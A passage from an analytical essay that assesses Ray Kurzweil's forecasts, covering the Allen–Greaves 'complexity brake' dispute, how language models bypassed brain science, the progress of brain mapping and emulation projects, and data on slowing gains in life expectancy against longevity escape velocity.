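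Allen and Greaves added that breakthroughs do not happen on a schedule. Their examples from neuroscience include long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons after heavy use, and neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself. According to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they also mentioned nuclear fusion and cancer research as fields where original discovery had not advanced exponentially.

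Irregular progress and increasing difficulty are separate claims, and only increasing difficulty is a brake. A field might advance in unpredictable jumps and still speed up on average, or it might advance steadily while each step takes more effort than the last.

How much a brake of this kind would delay human-level AI depends on numbers that Allen and Greaves did not supply. Suppose that brain scientists must work through a series of levels, that each level takes k times as much research as the one before, and that their research capacity (people, money and instruments together) doubles every T years. The total research they complete in t years then grows roughly as 2^(t/T), and the total they need for n levels grows roughly as kⁿ, so

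n ≈ t / (T · log₂ k)

If scientists' capacity and the difficulty of their work both grow exponentially, progress is linear. If each level is ten times as hard as the last and capacity doubles every year, the rate Kurzweil claims for brain scanning, scientists clear a level every 3.3 years, or about ten levels between 2011 and 2045. If capacity doubles only every ten years, they clear one. Even with a severe brake, scientists could have a complete theory of the brain by 2045 or hardly any progress towards one, depending on how many levels there are. AI Impacts made much the same criticism without the algebra, arguing that nobody can work out whether a goal will be reached by a particular date from the claim that progress is slow and has far to go.

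Allen and Greaves's evidence from AI research was that the programs of the day were brittle, the same fault Lanier had found in software generally. Each program did one thing well but failed at tasks just outside it. Allen and Greaves complained that AI could not infer that a tightrope walker must have an excellent sense of balance. This example came up on the forum LessWrong under the heading *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*.

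IBM's question-answering program Watson had shown its brittleness in public that February. It beat two of the most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. Both human players gave the correct answer, Chicago. *The New Atlantis* traced Watson's mistake to the lack of any word in the clue or the category that points strongly to Chicago. A person can find the answer by thinking about the airports of large American cities, whereas Watson relied heavily on associations between words.

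### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) on 19 October, a week after the article. He first complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, the book whose title he was parodying, since the only work of his that the article cited was the 2001 essay. Kurzweil had written the book specifically to answer critics of his earlier work, and *Kurzweil Responds* reproduces his list of their objections, including that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. His complaint is fair as a point of scholarship, but it doesn't answer Allen and Greaves's objection, because the 2001 essay already contains the software forecast they disputed, and the book may have addressed such criticisms at length without answering them successfully.

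Kurzweil drew a comparison with the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, yet the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. He argued that individual research projects are likewise unpredictable, but the overall trend in price-performance is smooth.

The comparison with thermodynamics depends on how many independent events contribute to the total. When an average of N independent random events occur in some period, the actual number typically differs from N by about √N, which is one part in a million for a trillion events but nearly a third for ten. The price of computing reflects the work of a very large number of engineers and firms, and Farmer and Lafond's tests found that cost trends in technology are moderately predictable. A theory of cognition might need only ten or so conceptual breakthroughs, and these depend on one another, so a delay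 in one can hold up several more. The comparison is therefore a reasonable defence of the computing curve, which Allen and Greaves mostly did not dispute, but a poor defence of a timetable for brain science.

Allen and Greaves remarked that such laws work until they stop working. Kurzweil replied that they were confusing one technology with the long-term trend, and again gave the example of transistors replacing vacuum tubes. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* argues that this amounts to assuming people will solve the hard problems of the future because they solved those of the past. That is a little harsh, since past successes are some evidence, but these successes were in hardware and can't show that someone will find a replacement for a stalled theory of the mind.

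Kurzweil called it "simply impossible" that every neural circuit in the brain is unique, because the genome is too small to hold so much design information. He also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He said researchers would first have to learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how functional modules connect. Kurzweil and his critics were therefore closer on the need for understanding than their tone suggests, and they differed mainly about how quickly it would come. But he did not regard brain science as indispensable. He wanted it to speed up a field that, as he noted in passing, had mostly "progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions".

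Kurzweil cited Watson as evidence that software was advancing. Watson had drawn its knowledge from ordinary documents, such as encyclopedia articles, so programmers had not had to enter each fact by hand. It was broader than earlier programs and won at *Jeopardy!*, which supports Kurzweil's argument, but it was still brittle enough to name Toronto as a U.S. city, which supports Allen and Greaves.

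A report by President Obama's science advisers, published in December 2010, contained better evidence on algorithms. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had studied a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about one minute. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. If this happened, Lanier's claim that software gets slower as hardware gets faster cannot be true in general. However, Grötschel's problem had an exact statement and a solution that anyone could check, while general intelligence had no comparable specification.

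### Copying a brain without understanding it

The economist Robin Hanson criticized a part of Allen and Greaves's argument that Kurzweil had partly accepted. Allen and Greaves had used the analogy of flight, which engineers achieved by finding general principles rather than by imitating birds. Hanson answered that a sufficiently detailed copy of a bird's body and movements would also fly. Engineers a century ago used principles because finding them was easier than making a detailed copy. It doesn't follow that people must understand the brain in the abstract before they can copy it.

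The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) made the same case in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, a day or so after the article appeared. He argued that if a brain's pattern of activity produces thought regardless of the material that carries it, then a sufficiently detailed model of a scanned brain will think, though its makers may understand it no better than people understand themselves.

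Allen and Greaves had anticipated part of this. They wrote that a scan of the brain's structure at one moment is not enough, because the model must also behave as the brain does over time. Cannon saw no reason why scanning should stay limited to structure and pointed to progress in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). This was a weak example because fMRI tracks changes in blood flow, which lag behind the activity of neurons by seconds, and each point in the image usually covers many thousands of cells.

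Hanson had a better argument that a copy of the brain could leave out a lot. People can still do most of what their jobs require after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug. The brain must therefore keep its signals fairly separate from most of its other physical processes, and a copier could ignore those processes. But drugs affect the mind because some of the brain's chemistry matters a great deal, and researchers would have to find out which parts.

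Copying a brain requires some understanding, but less than a theory of cognition. A technician could reproduce a computer chip transistor by transistor without knowing what its programs do, if they knew how a transistor responds to its inputs. Hanson and Cannon were right that Allen and Greaves had demanded too much understanding. But neuroscientists would still need to know how each type of neuron and connection behaves, which Allen and Greaves also thought was a long way off, and nobody has yet made a working copy of a human brain.

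### What language models changed

AI researchers made much faster progress by building from scratch. In 2012, a year after the exchange, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. They had trained it on two consumer graphics cards, and it got about 15% wrong, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Networks of broadly this type dated from the 1980s. The Toronto group had refined the training, but it also had far more labelled pictures and computing power than its predecessors.

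At first the new systems were as narrow as the old ones. Google's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go in March 2016. That May, Oren Etzioni, who ran the AI research institute that Allen had founded, said it would be difficult to apply the same kind of AI to other situations, according to Fortune (2016). Go has exact rules and a clear winner, unlike most human work. The next year Google's DeepMind used a single method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but each trained copy of the program could play only one of them.

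Large language models can do a much wider range of tasks. Each is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large collection of text. During training, the computer compares each prediction with the word that came next, slightly adjusts the network's billions of numbers to make the right word more likely, and repeats this across hundreds of billions of words or more. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion such numbers. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, although nobody had trained it separately for each task. Its successors write working programs and solve difficult mathematical problems.

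These systems easily make the inference about the tightrope walker. In 2011, a LessWrong commenter predicted that by the time an AI could do so, human-level AI would probably not be far off. That may still prove right, but AI made the inference well before any general agreement that human-level AI had arrived. The commenter's view that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence has held up better.

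Language models are the strongest evidence against the premise that building advanced software first requires a scientific understanding of human cognition. Their engineers had a network design, a training rule, and a great deal of text and computing power, but no detailed theory of the brain or of thought. They still can't explain in detail how a finished model reaches most of its answers, and a research field is now devoted to the question. The complexity brake is a much weaker objection in the case of AI because it slows the growth of understanding, and training produced broad abilities with rather little understanding.

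A defender of Allen and Greaves could argue that the models learn from text that people wrote, and so borrow from human cognition instead of building an equivalent from scratch. The models would indeed know very little without the text. But borrowing from human cognition this way evidently doesn't require a theory of it either, so anyone who offers this defence gives up the premise that such a theory is necessary.

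Other parts of their argument have held up better. They were right that faster hardware would not be enough by itself, since running 2011 programs on 2026 chips would not produce a chatbot. Language models depend on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and on many later improvements in training. The transformer may well count as one of the unforeseen intellectual achievements that Lanier thought necessary. Allen and Greaves's pessimism about brain science has also held up, though it now has much less bearing on the date of human-level AI. AI systems are still brittle, but less so and in stranger ways. A language model can handle an enormous range of subjects and still invent a reference or fail at a slight variation on a problem it has just solved. A broad but uneven AI in 2026 does not refute their conclusion about 2045, but it removes the main reason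 they gave for it.

AI did not advance through Kurzweil's plan of modelling the brain region by region. "The brain is not one big neural net", he wrote in his answer to Lanier. GPT-3, a stack of 96 layers with almost the same design, is fairly close to being one. Lanier had mocked the hope that a neural network might grow big and fast enough to have a moment of insight. Making networks larger worked better than either man expected, even though no network suddenly had such a moment.

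Kurzweil still deserves some credit for saying in 2001 that studying the brain was not the only route to human-level AI, and for recommending systems that organise themselves over hand-written rules. Biological neurons also inspired the first neural networks in the 1940s. But the brain research behind his software timetable contributed little to language models. Even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, as he predicted, he will have been largely wrong about how people would get there.

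Money also played a larger part than Kurzweil's hardware date allows for, since that date assumes a budget of $1,000. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because a company can recover such a sum from millions of users. Still, $100 million is 100,000 times $1,000, and by Kurzweil's formula the price of computing would take about fourteen years from 2023 to fall by that factor.

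## Reverse-engineering the brain on schedule

Engineers built language models without waiting for the brain research Kurzweil had counted on, but he had also set a deadline for that research. At the MIT debate in 2006, he forecast models and simulations of all several hundred regions of the human brain within twenty years, or by the end of 2026. According to KurzweilAI's transcript, he said about 20 regions had already been modelled. A year earlier, in an interview that Econlib (2005) quotes, he had called it conservative to expect effective models by the mid-2020s.

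The forecast was cautious by Kurzweil's standards. In it, he did not assume that models of the brain would keep pace with brain data. If "several hundred" means 300, going from 20 regions to 300 takes about four doublings, or one every five years. If the number of models had doubled every year, as he said brain data did, researchers would have finished in 2010.

### The size of the genome

Kurzweil argues from the size of the genome that the brain is simple enough to model. The genome has three billion letters, each of which is one of four and so takes two bits to store. That comes to about 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil gives as 800 million. Much of this is repetition. One sequence, called Alu, occurs 300,000 times by his count (geneticists put it at over a million), and a compression program can store the common pattern once. He estimated that compression would leave 30 to 50 million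 bytes, which he called a level of complexity "we can manage". In 2010 he said that about half of the 50 million bytes concerns the brain, and that 25 million bytes is about a million lines of code.

According to *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the biologist P. Z. Myers was responding to a press summary of Kurzweil's talk at that year's Singularity Summit. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers objected that the genome contains instructions for making proteins, along with regulatory switches that make cells respond to their surroundings, but no design for a brain. A brain forms as billions of cells divide, move and signal to one another, and what each cell does depends on its history and its neighbours.

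Myers chose a protein called RHEB as an example. It is a chain of only 184 amino acids, but its sequence does not tell a biologist that it activates one group of proteins and has the opposite effect on another. Researchers had to find that out by experiment. Anyone who wanted to simulate a brain from its genome would have to work out how every protein folds, what it binds to, and how the cells that contain it develop. (Myers also claimed that Kurzweil's method would shrink RHEB to 12 bytes. This is unfair, because the compression comes largely from repeats such as Alu. The protein's sequence takes 138 bytes of DNA and would hardly compress at all.)

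Myers predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions. He was right, but there was progress on protein folding, which he had called the essential first step. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements.

In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) quotes and answers parts of Kurzweil's reply. Kurzweil said he had predicted that the work would take two decades, not one, and had never proposed to derive a brain from its genome. He said he had used the byte count against people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain's structure is very repetitive. The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten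 billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

Myers was not persuaded, arguing that the information in a seed does not limit how complex the process it starts can become. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that Microsoft Word must be simple. He also said that neurons of the same type differ as much as snowflakes, and that these differences matter.

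Information theory gives each of them part of the argument. Mathematicians measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If G is the length of the compressed genome, M the length of a description of the machinery that reads it (the egg cell and the laws of chemistry), and E the information that comes from outside, including chance events, then

complexity of the brain ≤ G + M + E

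apart from a small constant. Interactions between cells add nothing to this total, however intricate they are, unless chance or the surroundings supply new information. So the genome does limit the complexity of the brain's inherited design, and Myers was wrong to deny it. But Kurzweil counted only G, and for an adult brain E is enormous. He told the MIT audience that the brain has 100 trillion connections. Naming the target of each one among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a full list would fill some 450 trillion bytes, about nine million times as much as the compressed genome. General rules of growth, chance and experience must settle nearly all of those details.

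The formula also leaves out effort. A short program can take a very long time to run, and it can be very hard to find or understand. For example, GPT-3's design and training procedure fit in a few thousand lines of code, while its 175 billion parameters fill about 350 billion bytes. This supports Kurzweil's view that a compact design can become capable by learning, but it also supports Myers, because reading the code does not explain what the trained network does.

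Myers's more damaging complaint was that Kurzweil never said how much neuroscientists knew, how much they needed to know or how quickly they were learning. Those figures can't be derived from the genome's size, so it cannot support a date for reverse-engineering the brain.

### Data and understanding

David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, accepted much more of Kurzweil's case. He agreed that the mind resides in the nervous system, that the tools for studying it were improving exponentially, and that scientists would one day solve the brain's long-standing mysteries. His one objection, in *The Singularity is Far* (Linden, 2011), was that Kurzweil confused collecting biological data with gaining biological insight, and that insight was growing only linearly.

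Linden's main example was the genome project, which was also Kurzweil's favourite. Sequencing had become exponentially faster and cheaper, yet nobody could look at the finished sequence and see what makes people human or how an egg becomes a baby. Geneticists had made deeper discoveries in those years, such as how chemical changes to DNA silence genes, but Linden credits these to small laboratories rather than the huge data sets. He says much the same of the Allen Brain Atlas, which maps where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. Researchers use it constantly, but it had led to few sudden insights.

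Data can grow exponentially while understanding grows linearly if each new insight takes twice as much data as the one before, which would be a mild form of Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. Linden does not offer such a calculation, however, and neither he nor Kurzweil has a unit for understanding. Linden's claim that understanding grows linearly is the impression of someone who had spent 28 years in the field. It deserves some weight, but no one can tell from it whether the goal is 20 years away or 200.

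By one measure, even the data have grown more slowly than Kurzweil claimed. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that the effective bandwidth of neural recordings, which combines the number of neurons with how often an instrument samples them, rose about a hundredfold after 2008. That is a doubling about every two and a half years, whereas yearly doubling would have produced a rise of about 131,000 times over the same 17 years.

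In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2015) thinks that research can even make the goal look further away. He compares neuroscience to astronomy, where the known universe grew faster than spacecraft improved. While futurists counted how many transistors would match the brain's neurons, neuroscientists were finding that a single neuron does far more than a transistor. But this objection applies only if an artificial mind needs those details, and language models do a great deal with artificial neurons much like those of the 1950s.

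Lincoln Cannon used his argument for copying a brain without understanding it first against Linden and later against Allen. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, accepted that understanding was growing linearly but pointed out that a copied genetic sequence works whether or not anyone understands it. In 2016 a team led by Craig Venter provided an example by making a bacterium with a synthetic genome of only 473 genes. It lived and divided even though the team did not know what 149 of those genes did. But the team put the genome into an existing cell, which already had the machinery to read it. A programmer who copies a brain into a computer has to supply the equivalent machinery by writing rules for how neurons behave.

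The science journalist John Horgan doubts that neuroscientists know enough to begin reverse-engineering the brain. The Human Genome Project started decades after biologists had worked out the genetic code, the rule by which DNA specifies proteins. Neuroscientists have no comparable rule for how a neuron's electrical pulses, or spikes, represent a perception or a memory. Horgan described the candidates in *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense*, published in Scientific American in 2013. In the 1920s Edgar Adrian found that touch neurons fired faster when he pressed harder, so the rate of firing carries some information. The timing of spikes may matter too, in which case the sequences 010101 and 100011, where 1 marks a spike, could mean different things even though each contains three spikes. Other researchers look for meaning in the joint activity of many neurons. The brain may use all of these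 codes, and work with artificial cochleas suggests that it can also develop new ones.

Horgan concludes that modellers cannot tell which features of the brain to include. He acknowledges in Scientific American's *Two More Reasons Why Big Brain Projects Are Premature* that some critics answered that this ignorance is a reason to start large projects. Engineers can sometimes work around this gap in knowledge. The speech implants of 2023 turn spikes into words without a general theory of how brains represent language, because a neural network learned the correspondence from one patient's attempts to speak.

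### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, set a much earlier deadline than Kurzweil's. He directed the Blue Brain Project, which used an IBM supercomputer to simulate a small piece of rodent cortex. In July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that a human brain could be built "within 10 years", and that if the work succeeded he would send a hologram to speak at TED. The promise appears in the transcript of *In Silico*, a documentary about him (Film Platform, 2024). Ten years later to the day, Orbiter (2019) reported that he had not succeeded.

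The early simulations were hard to judge because they did not do anything. Horgan made this point in 2010 in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, using observations by Terry Sejnowski, a neuroscientist who was himself optimistic about artificial brains. Neither Markram's model nor a rival "cat brain" at IBM had senses or muscles, and their activity resembled that of a brain asleep or having an epileptic seizure. Because the models did not see, remember or decide as an animal does, nobody could tell whether they had captured the features that matter.

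The European Union nevertheless backed Markram's larger plan, the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. Its official aims were more modest than those in his speeches. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* quotes a 2012 statement about laying "the technical foundations" for computer-based brain research, and the statement does not promise a simulated human brain. But Markram said the project could reconstruct and simulate one at the level of cells within a decade. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, suspects the project would not have won the funding without such a goal.

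Miryam Naddaf, a science writer, reports in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* that Markram and his two fellow executives cut much of the research on cognition in 2014, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter. One of them, Alexandre Pouget of Geneva University, said that simulations were valuable but would not be enough to explain how the brain works, and called the venture "an IT project", according to Freethought Blogs' *What are you going to simulate?* (2014). The project's board removed the three executives from control in 2015.

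By the time it ended in 2023, the project had received €607 million of a promised €1 billion. Its scientists had mapped about 200 brain regions in detail and modelled part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory. The model had 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. They had also begun a trial with 356 patients to test whether personalised brain models can help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. The project never simulated a whole human brain. Yves Frégnac, one of its members, told Naddaf that he saw only "bits of the brain". Independent experts later judged its results favourably, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, though EBRAINS is the project's successor and has an interest in the verdict.

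The atlas comes closest to the hundreds of regions in Kurzweil's forecast, but it records what the regions are made of and how they connect without reproducing their function. Markram's failure is only modest evidence against Kurzweil, because Kurzweil had allowed more time and because bad management and funding shortfalls explain some of the failure. Still, around 500 scientists in the project worked on a programme like Kurzweil's for ten of the twenty years he had allowed.

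### Wiring maps

Reverse-engineering the brain can mean mapping its wiring, simulating it, or explaining how it works. A wiring map, or connectome, records which neurons connect to which. A simulation is a program that behaves as the brain does. An explanation describes how a circuit does its job, clearly enough for someone to predict what would happen if the circuit were different. Researchers have advanced much further with maps than with simulations or explanations.

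To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut or shave it into extremely thin layers and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. In 2024 a large collaboration published the first map of a whole adult fruit-fly brain, from a female, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives the final count as 139,255 neurons. In 2025 another collaboration described a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the same tissue.

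The largest complete map, dated 3 September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly and took a decade to produce (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The table compares these results with counts for other animals, mostly from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

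| Brain or tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | about 6,200 | complete |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | not yet counted | people are correcting it |
| Fruit fly, female brain | 139,255 | 50 to 100 million | complete, 2024 |
| Fruit fly, male brain and nerve cord | over 166,000 | 125 million | complete, 2026 |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of cortex | over 200,000 cells of all kinds | 500 million | partly corrected, 2025 |
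| Mouse, whole brain | about 70 million | roughly 200 billion | none |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 100 trillion | none |

The human brain has about 520,000 times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system, and 800,000 times as many synapses. Mapping that many neurons would take 19 more doublings of the largest map, so at one doubling a year researchers would finish in 2045, the year of Kurzweil's Singularity. The actual pace has been slower. The largest map doubled nine times in the forty years between the worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and the male fly, and at that rate a human map would arrive around 2110. The growth rate since 2020, when the largest map covered 25,000 neurons in half a fly brain, gives a date of about 2068. Neither date is very reliable, because each growth rate is based on only two measurements.

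Cost is also a serious obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the actual cost today would be higher because human neurons are much larger than a fish larva's. Januszewski and Jain still describe modelling the human brain as "out of reach".

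### From a map to a working brain

Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, yet their models reproduce only particular behaviours. A wiring diagram shows where the synapses are but generally not how strong they are, or how hormones and other chemicals alter a circuit from minute to minute. To measure these things in a living animal, scientists would want to record every spike of every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet done this for even 90% of the neurons in any species.

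A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, whereas an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or say that it couldn't remember. A simulation might be enough for AI, but uploading a person's memories and personality, as Kurzweil hopes to do, requires an emulation.

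Fly research has gone furthest. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues gave each neuron in the map of a female fly's brain the same simple firing rule, and their model correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems demonstrated a version that controls a virtual fly's body. The Decoder noted that the company had released Shiu's brain model but not the new part that connects it to the body, so outsiders cannot check how much of the behaviour comes from the wiring. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, although nobody has mapped one.

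Researchers have run simulations close to the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips. These simulations use greatly simplified neurons, and because there is no wiring map of the human brain, the programmers have to estimate the connections. The simulations show that computers can handle a network of that size, as Kurzweil expected, but not that the network works like a brain.

A model can also predict what a brain will do without explaining it. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a model, trained on recordings of mouse visual cortex, that can predict how the neurons will respond to new kinds of images. Researchers still have to work out why the neurons respond that way. They have similar work to do with brain maps. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that one of the scientists who traced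 the male fly's taste circuits called the result a "hypothesis-generation tool" because it suggests which neurons to test next.

Researchers do explain how parts of the brain work, usually one circuit at a time. In September 2026 a team led from Columbia University combined a wiring map of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other evidence to show how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. Januszewski and Jain, whose group helped make the map, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. This looks more like the steady, piecemeal progress Linden described than exponential growth, though the large data set was essential to the result.

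Kurzweil's forecast for 2026 is true only if a "model" can be very crude. Neuroscientists have published some sort of mathematical model for many brain regions, but they do not have simulations of several hundred human regions that do what those regions do. He needed models of that quality because he expected them to supply what he called "the templates of intelligence" for AI. At the same debate he allowed a little longer for his most ambitious prediction, that within "a quarter century or so" detailed simulations would do the same things as the human brain. That puts the deadline at about 2031, and researchers cannot yet build such a simulation of a fly's brain.

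## Longevity and nanorobots: biological, engineering and regulatory delay

Kurzweil's medical forecasts involve a testing delay that his computing forecasts do not. Doctors may have to wait years to learn whether a treatment adds ten years to people's lives, whereas engineers can measure a new chip's speed in minutes.

In 2005 Kurzweil expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, when people would overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. Nanotechnology would mature in the 2020s and produce "nanobots", robots the size of blood cells that would destroy germs, correct errors in DNA and reverse ageing. A year later, in Scientific American's *Reprogramming Biology*, he wrote that within 15 years medicine would be adding more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. This is called longevity escape velocity, and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey had already urged people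 to take the prospect seriously in *Escape Velocity* (2004).

The 15 years ended in 2021. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil also claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (Kurzweil, 2024), he now expects "the most diligent and informed people" to reach escape velocity by around 2030. He has moved medical nanorobots to the 2030s and thinks that people will largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of that decade. In an essay for The Economist, quoted by NAB Amplify, he gives a range of 2029 to 2035 for escape velocity. Over 18 years he has postponed escape velocity by 8 to 14 years, while his date for human-level AI has stayed at 2029.

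### Medicine as an information technology

Kurzweil's forecasts rest on the claim that medicine has become an information technology, subject to the law of accelerating returns, and that its tools will become a thousand times more capable in a decade. He argues that drug discovery used to be hit or miss because researchers looked for substances that seemed to help, often without knowing why. Once they could read genomes, in his view, they could treat genes as software and learn to reprogram them.

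Kurzweil's usual evidence is that scientists took 15 years to sequence HIV but only 31 days to sequence the SARS virus. The first figure is wrong, since researchers isolated HIV in 1983 and published its full sequence in 1985. But sequencing did become much faster and cheaper. Kurzweil was also right about the importance of RNA interference, a way of switching off chosen genes. American regulators approved the first drug based on it in 2018, twenty years after scientists discovered the effect.

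Kurzweil's 2006 essay also cited torcetrapib, a drug Pfizer had designed to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by blocking an enzyme. He described it as effective in halting atherosclerosis, the cause of most heart attacks, and noted that Pfizer was spending a record $1 billion on its final trials. About five months later, in December, Pfizer stopped the main trial of some 15,000 patients because more people were dying on the drug than without it. Torcetrapib had raised HDL by about 70%, as intended, but it also raised blood pressure, and raising HDL turned out to protect the heart much less than cardiologists had believed.

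Kurzweil thought this kind of targeted design would replace hit-or-miss medicine. The chemists could hit their target precisely, but only a large trial could show that hitting it harmed patients. The case is an example of the gap between data and insight that Linden described in neuroscience.

### How fast life expectancy is rising

In October 2024 the Chicago public-health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues published a study in Nature Aging of death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Hong Kong and the United States. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, gains in life expectancy slowed in all of these places except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, whose people live longest, the team expected only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach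 100.

Olshansky's team defined "radical life extension" as a gain in life expectancy of 0.3 years per calendar year, roughly the twentieth-century pace, according to Peter Attia MD. That is about 110 days a year, less than a third of the full year that escape velocity requires. Neuroscience News' *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging* reports an actual average gain of six and a half years over the study period, or about 82 days a year.

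*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions of Western Europe in more detail. The table compares its results and Olshansky's with the 365 days a year needed for escape velocity.

| Population | Days of life expectancy gained per year | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Olshansky's ten populations, 1990–2019 | 82 | 4.5 times |
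| Longest-lived tenth of European regions, men, 2010s | 77 | 4.7 times |
| Longest-lived tenth of European regions, women, 2010s | 44 | 8.3 times |
| All 450 regions, men, 2018–19 | 55 | 6.6 times |
| All 450 regions, women, 2018–19 | 35 | 10.4 times |

These figures are for life expectancy at birth, whereas Kurzweil is concerned with the years an adult has left. The comparison favors him, because life expectancy at birth also rises when medicine saves children.

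Kurzweil's own figures are similar. His 2024 Economist essay says the average American or Briton gains six to seven weeks a year. *Life will be anything but boring*, a 2008 Mail & Guardian column that makes his case almost word for word, put the gain in the West at about three months a year and said that progress was "about to go into high gear". By 2019 the annual gain for European men had nearly halved since the mid-2000s. To reach 365 days by 2030, it would have had to double every four years from 2019.

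Escape velocity can also be expressed as a fall in death rates. In adults the risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so at age x the death rate is approximately

μ(x) = μ₀ · 2^(x/8)

A person's risk of death therefore rises by about 9% with each birthday. To keep it level, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by about 8.3% a year, or by 58% over a decade. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil likewise describes solving ageing as reaching a risk of death that no longer rises with age. A gain of 77 days a year corresponds to a fall in death rates of only about 1.8%. Olshansky's team calculated a steeper requirement, with a 9.5% cut in death rates needed to raise men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 and a 20.3% cut to raise women's from 88 to 89.

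Kurzweil limits his forecast to people who are diligent about their health, who he says already gain up to four months of life expectancy for each year they live. No population study follows that group, but four months a year is more than men gained in the 2010s even in the record-holding European region. Good habits also mostly give a one-time increase in life expectancy, such as the decade a person may gain by stopping smoking.

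### Trends and treatments for ageing

Slower gains in life expectancy do not prove that human life is close to a biological limit. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to forecast the lifespans of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, life expectancy had risen by 0.46 years with each successive birth year between 1900 and 1938. The forecast rise for the later births is between 0.22 and 0.29 years, and no group studied reaches an average of 100. But more than half of the slowdown comes from smaller gains among children under five, because so few of them now die in these countries that little further improvement is possible. In Switzerland, the contribution of people over 60 to the yearly gain hardly changed.

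Bonnet and colleagues also found that gains in life expectancy slowed much less in the longest-lived regions than elsewhere. The general slowdown after 2005 was closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, especially in parts of Germany and France. If those regions have fallen behind longer-lived ones, they can still catch up. This weakens the case for a fixed limit on life expectancy, though catching up with northern Italy would still leave Germany far from longevity escape velocity.

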